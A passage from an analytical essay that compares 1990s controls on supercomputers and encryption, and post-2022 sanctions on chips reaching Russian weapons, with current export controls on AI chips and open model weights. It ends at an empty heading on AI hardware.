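| 2002 | 190,000 |

The figures from 1996 onwards are for third-tier countries, and until August 2000 they applied only to civilian buyers there. Military buyers faced lower limits, starting at 2,000 in 1996. Between 1992 and 2002 the limit rose 974-fold, equivalent to almost exactly doubling every year.

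The export limit had to rise because the makers of powerful computers had stopped designing their own processors. Developing a processor cost so much that only sales of personal computers and workstations could cover it, so supercomputer makers bought the same chips and linked large numbers of them. Every improvement in an office machine then brought it closer to a supercomputer. When President Clinton visited the workstation maker Silicon Graphics in 1993, an employee asked him to raise the limit because the company's new workstations exceeded it.

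Apple's Power Mac G4, a desktop computer launched on 31 August 1999 at prices from \$1,599, is the best-known example. It scored above 2,000 MTOPS, the level above which a 1997 law required sellers to notify the Commerce Department before shipping a computer to a third-tier country. The government then had ten days to object. Apple used the restriction in a television advertisement that surrounded the G4 with tanks and called it a weapon. The government had decided in July to raise the notification level to 6,500 MTOPS, but the law required it to wait six months after telling Congress, so the old level applied to the G4 for about five months after its launch.

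By 2004 most new desktop computers scored between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson. Many of them would have needed a licence for export to China in 1996.

### Joining ordinary computers together

Even a limit that kept up with new processors could not deal with clusters, because no single machine in a cluster needed to exceed it. A cluster is a group of ordinary computers connected by a network, with software that divides one job among them. The hardware was on general sale, and anyone could download some of the software for free.

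How much a cluster could do depended on the job. Breaking a code by trying every possible key is ideal for a cluster, because each computer can test its own share of the keys independently. Weather forecasting is much harder to divide, because the weather in one place affects the weather next to it, so the computers must keep exchanging results. Goodman and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers ran a weather model on up to 16 IBM workstations, each rated at about 40 MTOPS. Together the workstations had a nominal rating of 640 MTOPS, compared with 500 for a single-processor Cray, but they took four times as long as the Cray. Adding machines beyond the eighth helped little. Even with connections a hundred times faster, the researchers expected the cluster to reach only half the Cray's performance.

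Clusters improved quickly, however, and by 1999 engineers had built some from readily available parts that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit the government set in August 2000. About twenty of the fastest mass-market processors available in the summer of 2000 had the same combined score as those clusters. Scientists at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, said people in China and India knew how to build such systems, though running one well was harder than putting it together.

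### The test

Goodman and colleagues argued that controls on computers make sense only if some problems of great importance to national security require high-performance computers, some hostile countries have the scientific and military skill to use the results, and the computers have features that allow governments to control them. Goodman and Wolcott kept these three premises in a 1998 follow-up with Patrick Homer, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*.

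They turned these premises into a test with numbers. Let *U* be the score of the most powerful computer that governments cannot realistically control, and *F* the score of the best one that a hostile country can make or obtain elsewhere. Let *A* be the lowest score on which someone can usefully carry out a particular application, such as designing a submarine. A control can hinder that application only if

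*A* > max(*U*, *F*)

If no important application meets this condition, the control has lost its purpose. If some do, the limit should be at least the larger of *U* and *F*, because a lower limit would burden sellers without stopping anybody. It should also be below the smallest *A* that is still out of reach, so that the control protects every application it can.

*U* is partly a matter of judgement. A computer is harder to control if it is small, cheap, sold in large numbers or sold through dealers, because its maker then loses track of it. Upgradable computers are also harder to control. In 1994 Silicon Graphics sold a two-processor machine for \$128,000 that a customer could expand to 18 processors by adding circuit boards, without the company knowing. Goodman and colleagues assumed that such machines became uncontrollable about two years after they went on sale, when a second-hand market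 had developed. This put *U* at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. Machines built in Russia, China and India had fallen behind that level, so *F* no longer mattered.

To find *A*, they asked the people who ran each application for the smallest computer that would do. For military weather forecasting, a forecast that divided a region into squares 45 kilometres wide needed over 10,000 MTOPS. The American armed services used Crays that scored 10,625 and considered them barely adequate. The test then gives a different answer as time passes:

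| Date | Uncontrollable level (*U*) | Needed for the forecast (*A*) | Can a control still hinder it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1995 | 4,000–5,000 | 10,000 | Yes |
| Late 1996 or 1997 | about 7,500 | 10,000 | Yes |
| Before 2000 | over 16,000 | 10,000 | No |

Export controls on computers could therefore keep this forecast from a hostile army for a few years at most, but they would protect more detailed forecasts for longer. The Americans were developing one with squares one kilometre wide for defence against chemical and biological weapons, and it needed a computer that scored about 21,000.

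Many famous applications had already failed the test. Lockheed designed the F-117A stealth aircraft on a computer that scored 189 MTOPS, and its senior scientists thought that one scoring 0.8 would have been just enough. Making the materials was the harder problem for a country that wanted such an aircraft. A first nuclear weapon needed no more than a personal computer, and later designs depended as much on data from test explosions as on computing. Code-breaking, one of the original reasons for the controls, divided so easily among ordinary machines that Goodman and colleagues no longer considered it a justification for them. About two thirds of the research and development applications they examined could run on computers whose export could not be controlled. The rest included designing quieter submarines and better sonar, which did not divide well among linked machines. The case for control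 was stronger for computers used in military operations. Nearly all the operational applications they examined, such as spotting incoming missiles from a ship in real time, needed at least 7,000 MTOPS, and many had to run on ships or aircraft with no space for a large set of linked workstations.

The weakest part of the test is *A*. American engineers supplied it, and they rarely had to work with less computing power. A poorer country willing to wait longer for results might manage with a slower machine. Goodman and colleagues acknowledged this, and also noted that better algorithms reduce the computing a given job needs. For both reasons, a control probably stops working sooner than the test predicts.

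### What the auditors found

The Clinton administration relied heavily on the study when it raised the limits in 1996. In *Export Controls* (1998), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the study had no empirical evidence that computers at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable. For example, estimates of how many machines a maker could keep track of ranged from about 200 to several thousand. The study also did not assess which hostile countries could use the computers for military purposes, though the government had asked for this. The study's principal author replied that the government did not collect the necessary data.

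These criticisms of the numbers are fair, but they do not undermine the reasoning behind the test. They also apply to the government's 1996 limit for military buyers, which was 2,000 MTOPS, less than half the level judged uncontrollable in the study. Officials could not explain to GAO how they had chosen that limit.

The auditors also found that looser rules had shifted the work of checking buyers from the government to the sellers. Computer export licences fell from 395 in 1995 to 42 in 1997, and companies had to decide for themselves whether a Chinese buyer was civilian or military. In one case, an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to illegal exports after 17 computers reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. Inspectors could visit a computer after delivery if the host country let them, but a visit confirmed only its location, not its use. Inspectors of data centres in Malaysia now have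 the same problem.

Two years later, the auditors concluded that the whole system was ineffective. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) pointed out that a limit of 28,000 MTOPS on single machines could not keep a country from building a 70,000 MTOPS cluster. MTOPS was also a poor measure of real performance, because it depended heavily on the processor's clock speed and left out factors such as how quickly the processor could fetch data from memory. The actual performance of two systems with the same score could differ by a factor of two. By law, the president had to report on all the military uses that a higher limit would allow, but his August 2000 report covered 22, while a study his officials had used listed 172.

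GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) criticized the increase to 85,000 on similar grounds. The next increase, to 190,000, was based on a forecast that servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors would soon be common. IT World Canada reported that when the auditors later surveyed ten companies, only one sold such a server. After a decade of raising limits too late, the government seems to have raised this one too early, based on claims by companies that wanted to sell the machines.

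In December 2005 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced MTOPS with a new measure, "adjusted peak performance", and the United States adopted it in April 2006. This measure counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of at least 64 bits, which scientific simulations use, and is expressed in weighted teraflops, or trillions of operations a second. The specialised processors in traditional supercomputers have a weight of 0.9, and ordinary processors 0.3. The new American limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops, so a computer made of ordinary processors could reach 2.5 trillion operations a second before it needed a licence. The change made the rules more lenient towards mass-market hardware, and people could still link machines that were each below the limit.

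### How far the parallel with AI chips goes

As with these computers, any fixed limit on AI chips covers cheaper and more common hardware each year. It already takes fewer than half as many B200s as H100s to reach the TPP limit in the November 2026 rule, and it will take even fewer of the chips that follow.

Training a large AI model resembles weather forecasting, because the chips must keep exchanging results and slow connections leave them waiting. Running a trained model is closer to code-breaking, since separate machines can answer separate users or try separate attacks. Scattered hardware is therefore much more useful for running a published model than for training a new one. But engineers in the 1990s steadily rewrote programs to run on clusters, and DeepSeek trained V3 on chips whose connections Nvidia had slowed to satisfy American rules. A control that relies on the difficulty of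 linking chips will weaken as engineers get better at linking them.

The parallel does not extend to demand. The computing needed for a given military application stayed the same or fell, and many users with tight budgets moved to cheaper machines, so *U* overtook one *A* after another. At the AI frontier, *A* is rising quickly because training runs have grown much faster than the price of computing has fallen. A government trying to keep a rival from training the best models can therefore expect the test to favour control for as long as that growth continues. The test goes against control if the government is trying to keep everyone from obtaining one dangerous capability, because the compute needed for that capability falls every year. Once someone publishes a model that has it, *A* drops to the compute needed to run the model.

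American aims have changed too. In the 1990s officials mostly relaxed controls as the computers on the market improved. *Change and Continuity in US Export Control Policy* describes the Biden administration's chip controls as an attempt to make the technological gap as wide as possible.

Production is also more concentrated now. TSMC makes nearly all AI chips, whereas dozens of companies made personal computers in 1995. Concentration alone would not have saved the older controls. American companies or their licensees already designed almost all the processors that mattered, but the same processors went into office computers, which no government was willing to restrict. The best AI chips, by contrast, are still a separate product that few people outside data centres buy.

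By one of Goodman and colleagues' measures, AI chips are already too numerous to control. Computer makers in 1995 expected to lose track of a product after a few thousand sales at most, and the largest designers of AI chips had shipped about 20 million by the end of 2025. Most of these chips are in large data centres, so they are easier to trace than workstations sold through dealers. They may become harder to trace once their owners start to replace them. One supercomputer maker told Goodman and colleagues that half its machines left their original site within four years. If AI chips follow the same pattern, millions of those sold in 2024 and 2025 will reach the second-hand market before 2030.

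## Controls on encryption software in the 1990s

In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of both computers and encryption software. Manufacturers had to build and ship each computer, but anyone with a copy of the software could duplicate it for free and send it abroad over a telephone line. Published model weights can spread the same way, so the encryption controls are a useful precedent for any attempt to restrict open models.

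Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. For most of the twentieth century its main buyers were armies and governments, and American law put it on the munitions list with weapons. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, would learn less if its targets used strong encryption.

The munitions list had stricter procedures than the list of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study requested by Congress, the State Department had no deadline for deciding on a munitions licence and did not have to consider whether the buyer could get an equivalent product elsewhere. For dual-use goods, the Commerce Department had to decide within 120 days and consider foreign availability.

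### Forty-bit keys

In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department made a deal with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software. Products that used either of two RSA algorithms could get quick export approval if their keys were no longer than 40 bits (Diffie and Landau, 2005, *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*). The National Research Council found no technical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise. Banks could buy stronger products for financial transactions, and American-owned companies abroad could usually get a licence for them.

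A 40-bit key is a string of forty ones and zeros, so it has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. An eavesdropper can try them all. Each extra bit doubles the number of values, so a 128-bit key has 2⁸⁸ (about 3 × 10²⁶) times as many as a 40-bit key.

In July 1995 the programmer Hal Finney posted a recording of a session between Netscape's web browser and its online shop, encrypted with a 40-bit key, and challenged others to decrypt it. Damien Doligez, of the French computing institute INRIA, decrypted it in eight days with about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers. *SSL message broken* (1995), a mailing-list post by a user called That Whispering Wolf, reproduces his announcement. His machines tested an average of 850,000 keys a second and found the right key after searching slightly more than half of the possible keys. Another team had found the same key about two hours earlier.

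| Key length | Number of keys compared with 40 bits | Time for Doligez's machines to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1 | 15 days |
| 56 bits | 65,536 times | 2,700 years |
| 64 bits | 16.8 million times | 690,000 years |
| 128 bits | 3 × 10²⁶ times | 1.3 × 10²⁵ years |

Netscape replied that a thief had cheaper ways to get a credit card number, because the computing time was worth about \$10,000 and reading a second message would take another eight days. Doligez agreed that the break had almost no technical significance, because experts already knew it was possible, according to *WhiSSLing in the Dark* (1995), a news report. But he estimated that about 80 ordinary Pentium PCs could have done the job. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) repeated the break in eight days on a single \$83,000 graphics computer, whose maker valued the computing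 time at \$584.

Faster hardware weakens a long key very slowly. If the search speed available for the same money doubled every two years, a 128-bit key would take 176 years to become as weak as a 40-bit key was in 1995. A 56-bit key is less secure than its row in the table suggests, because special-purpose hardware can search much faster than office workstations. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a 56-bit key in under three days with a machine costing less than \$250,000.

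### PGP and the Bernstein case

Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer with no background in cryptography, released an email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in 1991. It used keys far longer than the export rules allowed. Copies spread over the internet, and by 1995 people worldwide could get it. A federal grand jury investigated Zimmermann for more than a year, but prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without giving a reason.

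Diffie and Landau suspect that this was partly due to a book. MIT Press had printed PGP's source code, the version of a program that people write and read, in a typeface that scanners could easily turn back into a file. The government did not challenge the book. In 1994 it had ruled that a cryptography textbook containing complete programs could be exported freely, but that a diskette with the same programs needed a licence. Anyone willing to type or scan the pages could get around that restriction.

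Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, noticed that the rules covered encryption but not hash functions, which turn any input into a short output of fixed length. He wrote a program called Snuffle to show how easily a hash function could become an encryption system. Its source code filled fewer than four printed pages. The State Department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence to publish it, so he sued in February 1995.

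In the Bernstein case, the district court ruled in 1996 that source code is speech under the First Amendment. On appeal, in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of three Ninth Circuit judges agreed that the licensing rules were unconstitutional. They reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. Under the rules, officials could refuse permission to publish on vague national security grounds, with no firm deadline and no court review. The government argued that it was regulating what the code did, not what it expressed. The majority answered that speech keeps its protection even if it also has a practical function.

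The ruling never became settled law because the court withdrew it so that a larger panel could rehear the case. In April 2000 the court sent the case back to the district court because the government had loosened the rules. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome, but in 2003 the district court held that he lacked standing to sue, according to Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

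### Foreign products

Foreign companies also sold encryption. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than an earlier survey in December 1997. At least 167 of the 805 used strong algorithms. Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that campaigned against the controls, helped pay for the survey. The count also doesn't measure how many people used the products.

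The National Research Council had looked at product literature from an earlier version of the survey and found many foreign products badly designed. One British program accepted a one-character key. But the council had no reason to think comparable American products were better, and Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign and American products about equal in average quality.

The controls could cost American companies business. The German company Brokat, for example, offered German banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers, and eventually won half of the European market for internet banking software. Encryption itself brought in no more than a tenth of Brokat's revenue, so American companies lost much more than encryption sales.

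### What the controls achieved

Senior intelligence officials told the National Research Council that interception would inevitably become harder in the long run. The controls aimed to delay that, so they could succeed without keeping encryption out of foreign hands altogether. They were well suited to this because most people use whatever encryption comes with the products they already have. American companies accounted for over half of the world's information technology sales and made about half of their own sales abroad. Selling separate versions at home and abroad was expensive, so many companies limited the encryption in their main product to what the export rules allowed.

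Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit encryption module. Netscape sold a 128-bit browser in American shops, but far more Americans used the 40-bit version because they could download it. A government study in January 1996 found no foreign general-purpose software with encryption. Foreign encryption products were mostly separate security programs, which people found less convenient and used less.

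Delaying encryption in ordinary products helped the NSA even though some of its targets had strong encryption. When few people encrypt their messages, an encrypted message stands out as worth recording. Diffie and Landau point out that widespread use of even 40-bit encryption would have seriously hindered interception, because the equipment has only a fraction of a second to select which messages to keep. Although they opposed the controls, they conclude that the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years.

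It is less certain how much of the delay was due to the controls. The National Research Council noted that few people used encryption even in the United States, where the law did not restrict it, so lack of interest must explain part of the low use abroad. But this comparison understates the effect of the controls, because the export limit also weakened the products Americans used.

The controls did much less to stop anyone determined to have encryption. Major powers designed their own, and individuals could download PGP. The controls could still help the NSA, which gains something from every conversation it can read. Controls that determined groups can evade would be much less useful against the misuse of AI, where one such group may be enough to cause the harm.

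### The liberalisation of January 2000

The US government relaxed its controls in stages. In 1996 it moved most encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's rules, and in September 1998 it made 56-bit products easier to export, though by then customers wanted 128-bit encryption. A bill to relax the controls further had passed five committees of the House of Representatives by September 1999, when Vice President Al Gore announced that the administration would do much the same by regulation.

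The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) took effect on 14 January. Companies could export encryption of any key length to private buyers, usually after a single technical review. They could also export retail products to foreign governments, but still needed a licence to export other products to them. The rule kept the existing restrictions on seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism.

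The rules were most lenient for published source code. Anyone could post it on the web without a review, provided they sent the bureau a copy or the web address by the time it went up. They did not have to check who downloaded it, and people who later used the code did not have to notify anybody. The bureau said this was partly to take account of open-source software, which programmers share freely and often develop together.

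Diffie and Landau argue that the old policy assumed an identifiable manufacturer controlled the finished product, which was not true of open-source software. They also credit the growth of online commerce, which needed encryption, and the armed forces' wish to buy ordinary commercial software with good security. Because these pressures coincided with a court case the government might have lost, the episode does not prove that free copying alone would have ended the controls.

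### FREAK and Logjam

Many web servers kept supporting the weak export versions after the rules that required them had ended, so that old browsers could still connect. In 2015 researchers found two ways to make modern browsers use the weak versions.

RSA is a form of public-key encryption, which lets two parties communicate securely without sharing a secret in advance. Its security depends on the difficulty of factoring a large number into two primes, and the export rules had limited that number to 512 bits in "export-grade" RSA. When a browser opens a secure connection, it sends the server a list of the encryption methods it supports, and the server chooses one. In the FREAK attack, disclosed in March 2015, an attacker who controls the network between them alters the browser's message to request export-grade RSA. The server sends back a 512-bit key, authenticated by its certificate. The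 browser should reject a key it did not request, but a bug made many browsers accept it.

Factoring the key took about seven hours, according to the technology news site LWN. That is too slow to intercept a live conversation, but many servers kept the same export key for long periods, so an attacker could break a site's key once and then impersonate the site to later visitors. *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (Virus Bulletin, 2015) reported that more than a third of sites with trusted certificates were vulnerable. *The legacy of export-grade cryptography in the 21st century*, a talk by the cryptographer Nadia Heninger, put the share among popular sites at 10%. The NSA's website still supported the weak keys, according to the discoverers' bug report, archived by Vulners.

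Logjam, disclosed that May, affected every popular browser because the flaw was in the protocol itself. It attacked Diffie–Hellman key exchange, in which each side picks a secret number *x* and sends the other

*y* = *g*ˣ mod *p*

Here *g* and a large prime *p* are public, and "mod *p*" means the remainder after dividing by *p*. An eavesdropper who can work out *x* from *y* can read the conversation. Export versions used a 512-bit *p*. Most of the work of breaking the exchange depends only on *p*, so an attacker can do that work once and reuse the results against every server that uses the same prime.

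That preparation took researchers about a week per prime on a cluster's spare capacity, according to *The New South Wales iVote System* (2015). The paper also found that an attacker could have used Logjam against any voter's session in a live online election in Australia. *No Need for Black Chambers* (2015), a survey of email servers, found the same 512-bit prime at almost a million internet addresses, or 64% of those it scanned successfully on the main email port.

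Neither attack would have worked as it did if the export rules had not led companies to build deliberately weak versions of their software. The rules were not the only cause, since server operators could have switched off the weak options at any time after 2000, and FREAK also required a programming mistake in the browser. Nvidia's weakened AI chips for China carry no similar risk, because a slower chip does not expose its owner's data.

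### Published weights and published code

Nobody can recall copies of published weights or source code, so a licensing rule for either would have to prevent the first publication. When the United States proposed to control model weights in January 2025, it exempted open weights.

Encryption software was much harder to control at its source than large AI models are, because writing it required no scarce equipment. Zimmermann was new to cryptography when he wrote PGP, and it ran on an ordinary personal computer. If the government had stopped him, a skilled programmer in another country could have written something similar from published mathematics. A large AI model requires a very expensive training run, and the biggest models need server hardware to run. Controls on chips can therefore affect who trains new models and, to some extent, who can run existing ones.

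AI models also go out of date faster than ciphers. A sound cipher can remain secure for decades, so publishing it once could give everyone lasting protection. A rival that depends on open models needs someone to keep releasing new ones, but a person who wants to misuse a model for something it can already do needs only that model.

The *Bernstein* opinion would give a developer who wanted to publish weights only limited help in an American court. The judges protected source code because people write it for other people to read. They expressly left open whether the same protection covers object code, the version translated from it for a computer to run. Weights look more like object code, since nobody can read billions of numbers as an explanation. A developer could reply that researchers study weights to learn how models work, and that publishing them is part of science. Even if the US government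 won that argument, its licensing rule would not bind Chinese developers publishing from China, who make most of the leading open models.

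## Ordinary chips in Russian weapons after 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and its allies restricted exports of the ordinary electronic parts that Russia puts in its weapons. Unlike encryption software, these parts have to cross a border physically. But many cost only a few dollars, and distributors sell them in huge numbers for cars, factory machines and household appliances. The controls on Russia test how well governments can restrict hardware that is cheap and common.

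### The controls and the shared list

The coalition consists of the United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and six other governments, but not China. *Written evidence submitted by Kevin J. Wolf to the UK Parliament* notes that the allies agreed to control items that only the United States had restricted before. American rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, an approach the United States had already used against Huawei.

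The Bureau of Industry and Security worked with the EU, Japan and Britain to draw up the Common High Priority List, which now covers 50 customs codes. The top tier covers integrated circuits, which Russia needs for precision-guided weapons and cannot make itself. Lower tiers cover wireless equipment, simpler electronic components, bearings, optical parts and computer-controlled machine tools. The list shows exporters, banks and customs officers which goods Russia is most likely to seek through third countries. However, the codes are broad, and the one for processors and controllers includes chips for both washing machines and missiles.

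### What was inside the weapons

In August 2022 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, reported on 27 Russian weapons and military systems that Ukraine had recovered. They contained at least 450 types of foreign component, according to RUSI's *Russian weapons used against Ukraine contain western electronics* (2022). American companies had made about two thirds of the components. HeraldLIVE's *Russian weapons in Ukraine are powered by hundreds of Western parts* (2022) attributes nearly a quarter of the Western parts to two of these companies, Analog Devices and Texas Instruments. Both mostly make everyday chips, such as those that manage power or convert sensor readings into digital signals. Only about 80 of the 450 types were subject to export controls, according to the Chartered Institute of Export & International Trade's *Western parts found in Russian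 weapons in Ukraine*.

RUSI's researchers examined many of the weapons directly and compared the parts with manufacturers' descriptions and serial numbers. RUSI's *矽生命線* (2022), the Chinese edition of the full report, acknowledges that some parts could be counterfeits from the grey market. The researchers assumed most were genuine, partly because they had seen internal Russian assessments describing a heavy dependence on foreign makers.

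*Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (Bilousova, Hilgenstock et al., 2024) analysed a Ukrainian government database of 2,797 foreign parts from Russian weapons. Companies based in coalition countries had produced 95% of them, and Chinese companies 4%. *Officials warn of transshipment risks as strategic tech reaches Russia* (Chuang, July 2026) reported that Ukraine had found Japanese-made parts, mostly civilian, in about 90% of the cruise missiles and drones used in attacks.

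### How much Russia still imports

Russia stopped publishing detailed trade statistics in 2022, so economists have to estimate its imports. They can add up the exports to Russia that other countries report, as the Bank of Finland's research institute did in BOFIT (2023), or use leaked or purchased Russian customs records of individual shipments. The KSE Institute, a research centre at the Kyiv School of Economics, has tried both methods and reached very different results.

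| Date of KSE estimate | Data | Russian imports of priority goods |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Records of individual shipments | \$8.77 billion in January–October 2023, 10% below the level before sanctions |
| April and July 2026 | Exports reported by trading partners | Down by more than half for an extended period |
| October 2026 | Both combined | Possibly at or above the pre-war level in 2023, then lower in 2024 |

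Hong Kong and China account for most of the discrepancy. According to KSE's *Official trade statistics may not fully reflect the true volume* (2026), Hong Kong's recorded exports of priority goods to Russia have more than halved since the invasion, but its actual exports may have doubled. KSE puts the possible undercount at \$5–6 billion for Hong Kong and \$6–7 billion for China. Almost all of China's undercount is in microelectronics, the one category in which estimated imports have stayed above pre-war levels throughout. The coalition most wanted to keep microelectronics from Russia, but the controls seem to have done less to reduce imports of them than of any other priority goods.

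The October estimate deserves the most weight because it draws on both kinds of data, but the fall in 2024 is less certain. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026) reports that the shipment records available to researchers have been incomplete since 2023, and missing records would make imports appear lower than they were.

### Denial, delay and higher cost

An export control can deny a buyer the goods, delay their arrival or make them more expensive. In 2022, some experts hoped that controls would deny Russia the components it needed for weapons. Jack Watling, a researcher at RUSI, said in the institute's *Tighter export controls on electronics could hamper Russia's war effort* (2022) that without them Russia could not replace the weapons it had used. The controls did not stop Russian missile production. Bilousova and colleagues cite Ukrainian government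 estimates that Russia made about 50 missiles a month in 2022 and about 115 a month by the end of 2023.

KSE's researchers still see the controls as powerful, because Russia kept using Western parts and had apparently found no good substitutes. This evidence is weaker than it seems, since a weapons maker has little reason to redesign a missile around Chinese chips while Western ones keep arriving. The researchers also argue that, without the controls, a country expanding its arms industry would have imported far more. That is plausible, so steady imports do not prove that the controls had no effect. But missile output more than doubled, which suggests that chips were not the main limit on production.

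Russia has replaced some Western goods. According to KSE's *Russian Sanctions Circumvention* (2026), producers outside the coalition supplied 55% of Russia's priority imports in 2023 and now supply about 67%. The controls may therefore have pushed Russia towards Chinese goods more than they reduced what it could buy.

Russia's reported chip imports fell to well under half their pre-war level within weeks of the invasion, but began to recover by late 2022 as Chinese supplies grew. Chips now seem to reach Russian weapons quickly. *U.S. chips made in 2026 found in Russian attack drone* (2026), a report from the little-known outlet YAC News, describes a drone shot down near Kyiv with American chips dated March 2026. If the dates are right, those chips went from the factory to the battlefield in under nine months.

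To measure the higher cost, Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026), in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, calculated the premium that Russia pays for each type of good:

premium = (price Russia pays ÷ price other buyers pay) − 1

A premium of 100% means Russia pays double. In 2025 Russia paid Chinese sellers about 300% more than China's other customers did. But the premium over world prices on Russia's imports from all suppliers was below 50% for most of the war, and it seems to have fallen recently.

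Both can be true because China usually sells cheaply. Suppose a part costs \$3 on the world market, and Chinese sellers charge \$1 to most customers and \$4 to Russia. Russia then pays 300% more than most of China's customers and 33% more than the world price. The world price is the better guide to the controls' effect, because it is closer to what Russia would have paid if it could still buy from anyone. Neither comparison isolates that effect, because Russia already paid China a premium in 2021, and because one customs code can cover both cheap and expensive versions of a product, so a buyer who needs the better version will seem to be overcharged.

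Higher prices also mean that Russia gets fewer goods for the same money. If each item cost 50% more, its prewar spending would buy a third fewer items. Machine tools are one area where the cost may be a real burden. Russia used to buy most of them from coalition countries and now pays China a premium of nearly 300%, but it still imports more of them than before the war.

Even a large premium on ordinary chips adds little to the cost of a weapon. *РФ закупает чипы для ВПК через Китай, маскируя их под секс-игрушки*, a Ukrainian news report on research by the anti-corruption group NAKO, describes a consignment of 10,000 integrated circuits worth \$17,214, or about \$1.72 each. If a missile used 100 such chips and their price quadrupled, the missile would cost about \$516 more. At 100 chips each, the 115 missiles Russia built in a month would need 11,500 chips, slightly more than that consignment.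 Real missiles need many different chips, some much more expensive, but the quantities are small enough to hide easily.

### Routes through third countries

The seller of those 10,000 chips was a company in Shenzhen that publicly described itself as a maker of "smart" sex toys. In just over two years, it sent one Russian importer at least 30 consignments worth about \$426,000 in total. Many shipments are this small. The Trade Integrity Project, which collects public and leaked data, lists 393,000 shipments of priority goods to Russia from 53 jurisdictions, averaging about \$12,000 each.

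Trade on this scale is very hard to find in national statistics. Coalition countries export so much to Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates that Risinger and colleagues could not separate goods bound for Russia from legitimate trade. *Data under the lens* (2025), by the Polish research centre OSW, found that EU exports of controlled goods to countries outside the embargo had risen in value while their volume dipped. Smugglers paying more for scarce goods would produce that pattern, but so would legitimate customers buying more advanced products.

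The discrepancies are largest in Central Asia. Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions risks, reports that Kyrgyzstan recorded \$4.8 billion of imports from China in a year when China recorded nearly \$22 billion of exports to Kyrgyzstan. These totals cover all goods, some of which may have been passing through Kyrgyzstan. The Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank quoted by Kharon, thinks both figures are wrong and the Kyrgyz government is trying to hide smuggling into Russia.

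### Which enforcement measures worked

Pressure on banks produced the clearest change in the trade figures. In December 2023 President Biden authorised sanctions on foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's arms industry. Losing access to dollars would cost a bank far more than it earns from a few electronics exporters, so it has good reason to refuse them. The US Treasury reportedly warned Indian banks in July 2024. India's exports to Russia of simpler electronic components, navigation equipment and cameras, which had been at most \$10 million in a typical month of 2023, reached \$137 million that August, then fell 95% to \$7 million in September.

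Risinger and colleagues attribute this mainly to the threat, and partly to efforts by Russia and India to balance their trade. The threat had less effect on China. Risinger and Hilgenstock found no immediate rise in the premium Russia paid Chinese sellers after Biden's order, although a rise would be expected if the order had made Chinese supplies scarcer. Sellers can also move to other countries. Malaysia's exports of bearings, optical parts and similar goods peaked at \$20 million in August 2024 and then collapsed, but Thailand's exports of priority goods reached a record \$32 million in February 2025.

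The results of listing intermediaries are less visible. One batch of American listings in early 2024 included 30 companies outside Russia, 16 of them with a presence in Turkey and eight in China, according to BakerHostetler's *Current State of U.S. Export Controls* (2024). A listing cuts a company off from American goods, but a small trading firm can close and reopen under another name, and a listing has no effect on a company that has already made the only shipment it planned.

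Governments have also asked more of manufacturers and distributors, because these companies know who the first buyer is. For goods under the nine codes of greatest concern, the Bureau of Industry and Security recommends that exporters question customers before a sale, and it offers a form for customers to certify their answers (Kelley Drye, *Commerce Department Publishes Best Practices to Prevent High-Priority Items From Being Diverted*). Bilousova and colleagues wanted meaningful fines for companies that fail to check. YAC News counts \$5.6 million in American fines on six firms since January 2025 over exports to Russia. That is less than a thousandth of the value of the priority goods Russia imported in ten months of 2023.

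European enforcement is also active but modest in scale. Finnish customs alone handled 58 cases between the start of 2025 and March 2026, according to Duane Morris' *Finland investigation into exports of 135 trucks to Russia referred to prosecution* (2026). The EU can also ban exports of chosen goods to a country that helps Russia evade sanctions. Euromaidan Press reported that the first planned use of this power covered only machine tools for Kyrgyzstan, which supplied 1.1% of Russia's battlefield goods in 2023, compared with 69% from China and Hong Kong. Deryugina and Shepotylo (2026), in *China's Support for Russia*, argue that the EU should offer China better market access in return for ending military-related supplies, and threaten consequences if it refuses. They accept that China might retaliate, and that risk probably explains why the EU began with Kyrgyzstan.

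### The burden on transit countries

Countries that never adopted the controls bear part of the cost of enforcing them. Their banks must investigate customers to keep access to dollars, and honest exporters may lose a payment because they trade in the same goods as smugglers. To help companies in these countries, the UK government has published the *Common High Priority Items list* (2023) in languages including Armenian, Kazakh, Uzbek and Turkish.

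According to Risinger and colleagues, Central Asian states changed their behaviour after American warnings much as India did. But a government under pressure can reduce the trade it reports without reducing the trade itself. Kazakhstan's available figures for priority goods end in February 2024, two months after Biden's order, and Thailand's end with its record month. Both countries often publish late, so the missing figures do not prove concealment. Still, a fall in official exports is weak evidence that a warning worked.

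### Comparison with AI hardware

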